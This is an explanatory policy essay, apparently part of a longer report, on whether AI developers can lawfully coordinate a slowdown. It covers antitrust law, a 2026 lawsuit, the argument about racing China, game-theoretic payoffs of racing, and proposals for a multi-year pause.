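American competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge much cooperation between competitors by weighing its benefits against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement whatever the justification, including those whose only purpose is to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that an agreement on the pace of AI development could fall into this group. Companies would be at less legal risk if they funded safety research together and each set its own timetable.

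A safety motive may not protect agreements between AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

On 18 September, within a week of the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit, suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs treat the essay and the replies to it as the main evidence of a deal. They argue that customers get less for their money if AI improves more slowly. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, but they say competitors may not decide together "that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News,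 *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). Public expressions of support are weak evidence of an agreement, but a signed agreement to slow down would give future plaintiffs a much stronger case.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). By October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, 2026).

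Officials were unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said in a personal capacity that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects similar views from current and former enforcers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't forbid it.

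These experts generally think that existing law, perhaps with new official guidance, is enough. The usual model is a 2014 statement in which the two federal antitrust agencies explained that companies could share technical information about cyber threats. Guidance is quicker to produce than a new law, but it only describes how the agencies intend to act. Private plaintiffs can still sue, and judges may find the guidance persuasive but don't have to follow it. An article in Lawfare suggests that Congress could go further and create a safe harbour, which would legally protect defined kinds of safety cooperation.

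However, guidance of this kind helps most with the cooperation that is already least risky. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* lists forms of cooperation ranging from sharing accident reports to agreeing to pause development when a model breaches a safety threshold. The 2014 statement is a good precedent for sharing accident reports but a poor one for agreeing to pause, because competitors are supposed to make decisions such as when to release a product separately.

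Companies can avoid the problem by asking Congress for a speed limit and then obeying it. Even the plaintiffs say companies are free to ask. Each company can also slow down on its own and watch what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's September game, firms hold back without a signed agreement because each knows that its rival will speed up if it does.

### The argument about China

The national version of the displacement argument puts the United States in the place of the careful firm. Its proponents argue that if American developers slow down, China will take the lead and the world will be worse off. Wang and Bequelin write in *Las empresas de IA antiestadounidenses de Estados Unidos* that nearly every serious proposal in Washington to limit American AI companies meets this objection.

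Trump has made the race government policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his reasoning: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September he rejected calls for a slowdown and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). He also said that strong regulation would bankrupt the companies asking for it.

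Amodei accepts part of the argument. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. The measured lead is about seven or eight months. If American companies worked at half speed while a Chinese rival seven months behind worked at full speed, the rival would catch up after 14 months. By then the Americans would have made seven months' progress in 14 months, gaining seven months for safety work. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which would require either a bigger lead or slower Chinese progress.

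The real limit may be a little looser, because Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models and would have less to copy. Better security and tighter chip controls could also lengthen the lead, as Aschenbrenner argued.

The argument is weaker where it relies on nationality as a measure of how careful a developer is. In the July safety index, the American company xAI scored below the Chinese developers Zhipu and Alibaba. The three most careful companies are American, so American frontier developers are probably safer on average, but that reflects those particular firms, not their nationality. Many people who make the argument mainly fear what an authoritarian government would do with powerful AI. That fear is serious, but it is separate from the risk of developers losing control of a system, which exists in democracies too.

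Wang and Bequelin share the fear but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the United States cannot win a race to the bottom, because China's government can order companies to pursue its goals and make them hand over data on a scale no democracy should imitate. They think America's advantage is accountability, because hospitals and schools will adopt AI more readily if clear rules apply when it goes wrong. This is plausible for hospitals. But the Defense Department dropped Anthropic over the company's limits on Claude, so some important customers count restraint against a developer.

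### Is racing in a country's own interest?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask whether racing would benefit the country that races. They identify four assumptions behind the argument for racing: AGI is feasible soon, sole control of it would let a state dominate all others, a country's security depends on who gets that power, and some other state is racing or will race. They first grant all four and still think racing is a mistake, because the winner would be exposed to most of the same disasters as the loser.

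They describe five such disasters, each of which could kill at least 100 million people or be comparably bad. AI could escape control, or somebody could misuse AI that obeys its owner. A state that feared losing the race could start a war to prevent it. Rapid changes, one after another, could overwhelm society, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. The five rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to doubt the others. For illustration, if the five were independent and each had a 5 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent.

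Shared dangers change the strategic problem. Start from the earlier payoffs: 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither state races, 2 if both do and 0 for holding back alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one racing state creates enough danger to cost both states 2, and that two racing states create enough to cost each of them 3. A state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
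| State holds back | 3 | −2 |
| State races | 2 | −1 |

Racing is now better only if the rival races. If *p* is the probability that the rival races, holding back has an expected value of 3 − 5*p* and racing has an expected value of 2 − 3*p*, so the state should race only if *p* is above one half.

A state's own choice also affects *p*, the chance that its rival races. When *p* is 60 percent, racing is worth 0.2 and holding back is worth 0, so racing looks slightly better. But if racing would raise *p* from 60 to 90 percent, racing is worth −0.7 and holding back is better.

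Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Outsiders can't be sure of this, and Chinese policy could change quickly. But if the conclusion is right, an American sprint could prompt China to start racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the first state to build AGI would be able to dominate the rest. If it couldn't, coming second would be less disastrous and there would be less reason to hurry.

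Katja Grace made a related case in Time in 2023. She wrote that one side can at least get ahead and win in a classic arms race, but that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. She compared the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully. One person thinks that sprinting might break the ice, but bets that they can sprint more carefully than Bob, who might sprint anyway.

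That person is making the displacement argument. The comparison shows why the argument is tempting but dangerous, since even a careful sprinter puts weight on the ice. The comparison leaves out anything the first person across could do to help the others or stop Bob, which is what advocates of a lead hope for. Grace argues more broadly that the right choice depends on facts that are obscured when people call the situation an arms race, such as how much safety a slower pace adds, how bad it is to come second and how the others would respond. She also notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but matters a great deal to the researchers and investors who decide how fast to go.

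### A slowdown of many years

The AI Futures Project thinks Amodei's plan is too modest. Its August 2026 article, *How to pace the US frontier*, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AI above a given level of capability. The group had already published Plan A, an ambitious international proposal in which countries reach a deal before they regulate much at home. In the August article, however, the group accepts that starting with domestic rules may be better.

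Lifland expects the necessary slowdown to last many years, far longer than any American lead, so he thinks the United States will probably need a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show the Chinese government that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would restart development only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. Even then, he would have America go as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

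Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Disagreement about a pause comes largely from different guesses about how hard alignment is. American rules combined with chip controls might provide nearly enough time if alignment needs one extra year of work, but not if it needs ten. The US and China agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a slight improvement in relations, but they are still far from a treaty that limits development.

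### Which objections would justify going faster?

Critics of coordination often say that it protects the companies already at the top. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's evaluators a classic way to raise rivals' costs, because a burden that Anthropic has already accepted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone. The American Conservative argues that only rich companies can afford heavy regulation, and that a slowdown would let the leaders cut their enormous spending without fear of being overtaken by a more ambitious rival. It suspects that open-weight models are the real target.

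These are good reasons to watch who writes the rules and to exempt small firms far from the frontier, but they are poor reasons to accelerate. Displacement also aims to leave the market to a few careful companies, and rules that kept careless ones out would achieve much the same result without the extra speed. The objection would support acceleration only if the rules protected careless companies and a more careful newcomer had to overtake them.

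Coordination also delays benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of the world's roughly 170,000 daily deaths, delaying it by four months would mean that about 2 million people die who could have lived, or about 0.025 percent of the world's population. The delay would still be expected to save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.025 percentage points. If AI would prevent nearly all deaths, that threshold would rise to 0.25 percentage points. Someone who thinks pacing would reduce the risk by less than that has a reason to want faster progress, but the reason applies equally to careful and reckless developers.

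Cheating is a greater threat to coordination. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise. Evaluators with employee-level access could detect a good deal of cheating inside an American company, but nobody has built an equivalent system that would let the United States and China check each other. A country that feared secret progress would want a lead as insurance, though it could get much of that protection from security and chip controls, without building more advanced AI.

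The objection to coordination that most helps the case for acceleration is that some developers will stay outside any agreement. This matters less within the United States, because Congress could bind companies by law. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder, for example, attended the White House meeting without signing the Accord, but their companies would still have to obey a statute. But if a foreign developer was close behind, took much less care and had a government determined to race, a slowdown could give it the lead just as systems became dangerous. In Gan's model of two countries, a 12-month pause by the leader cut the risk sharply, but a ceiling that held the leader back late in the race raised it.

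Even then, going faster helps only if it would stop the outsider or make its systems less dangerous. Open-weight developers abroad are hard to address with either strategy, because no agreement binds them and faster progress at the frontier gives them better models to copy.
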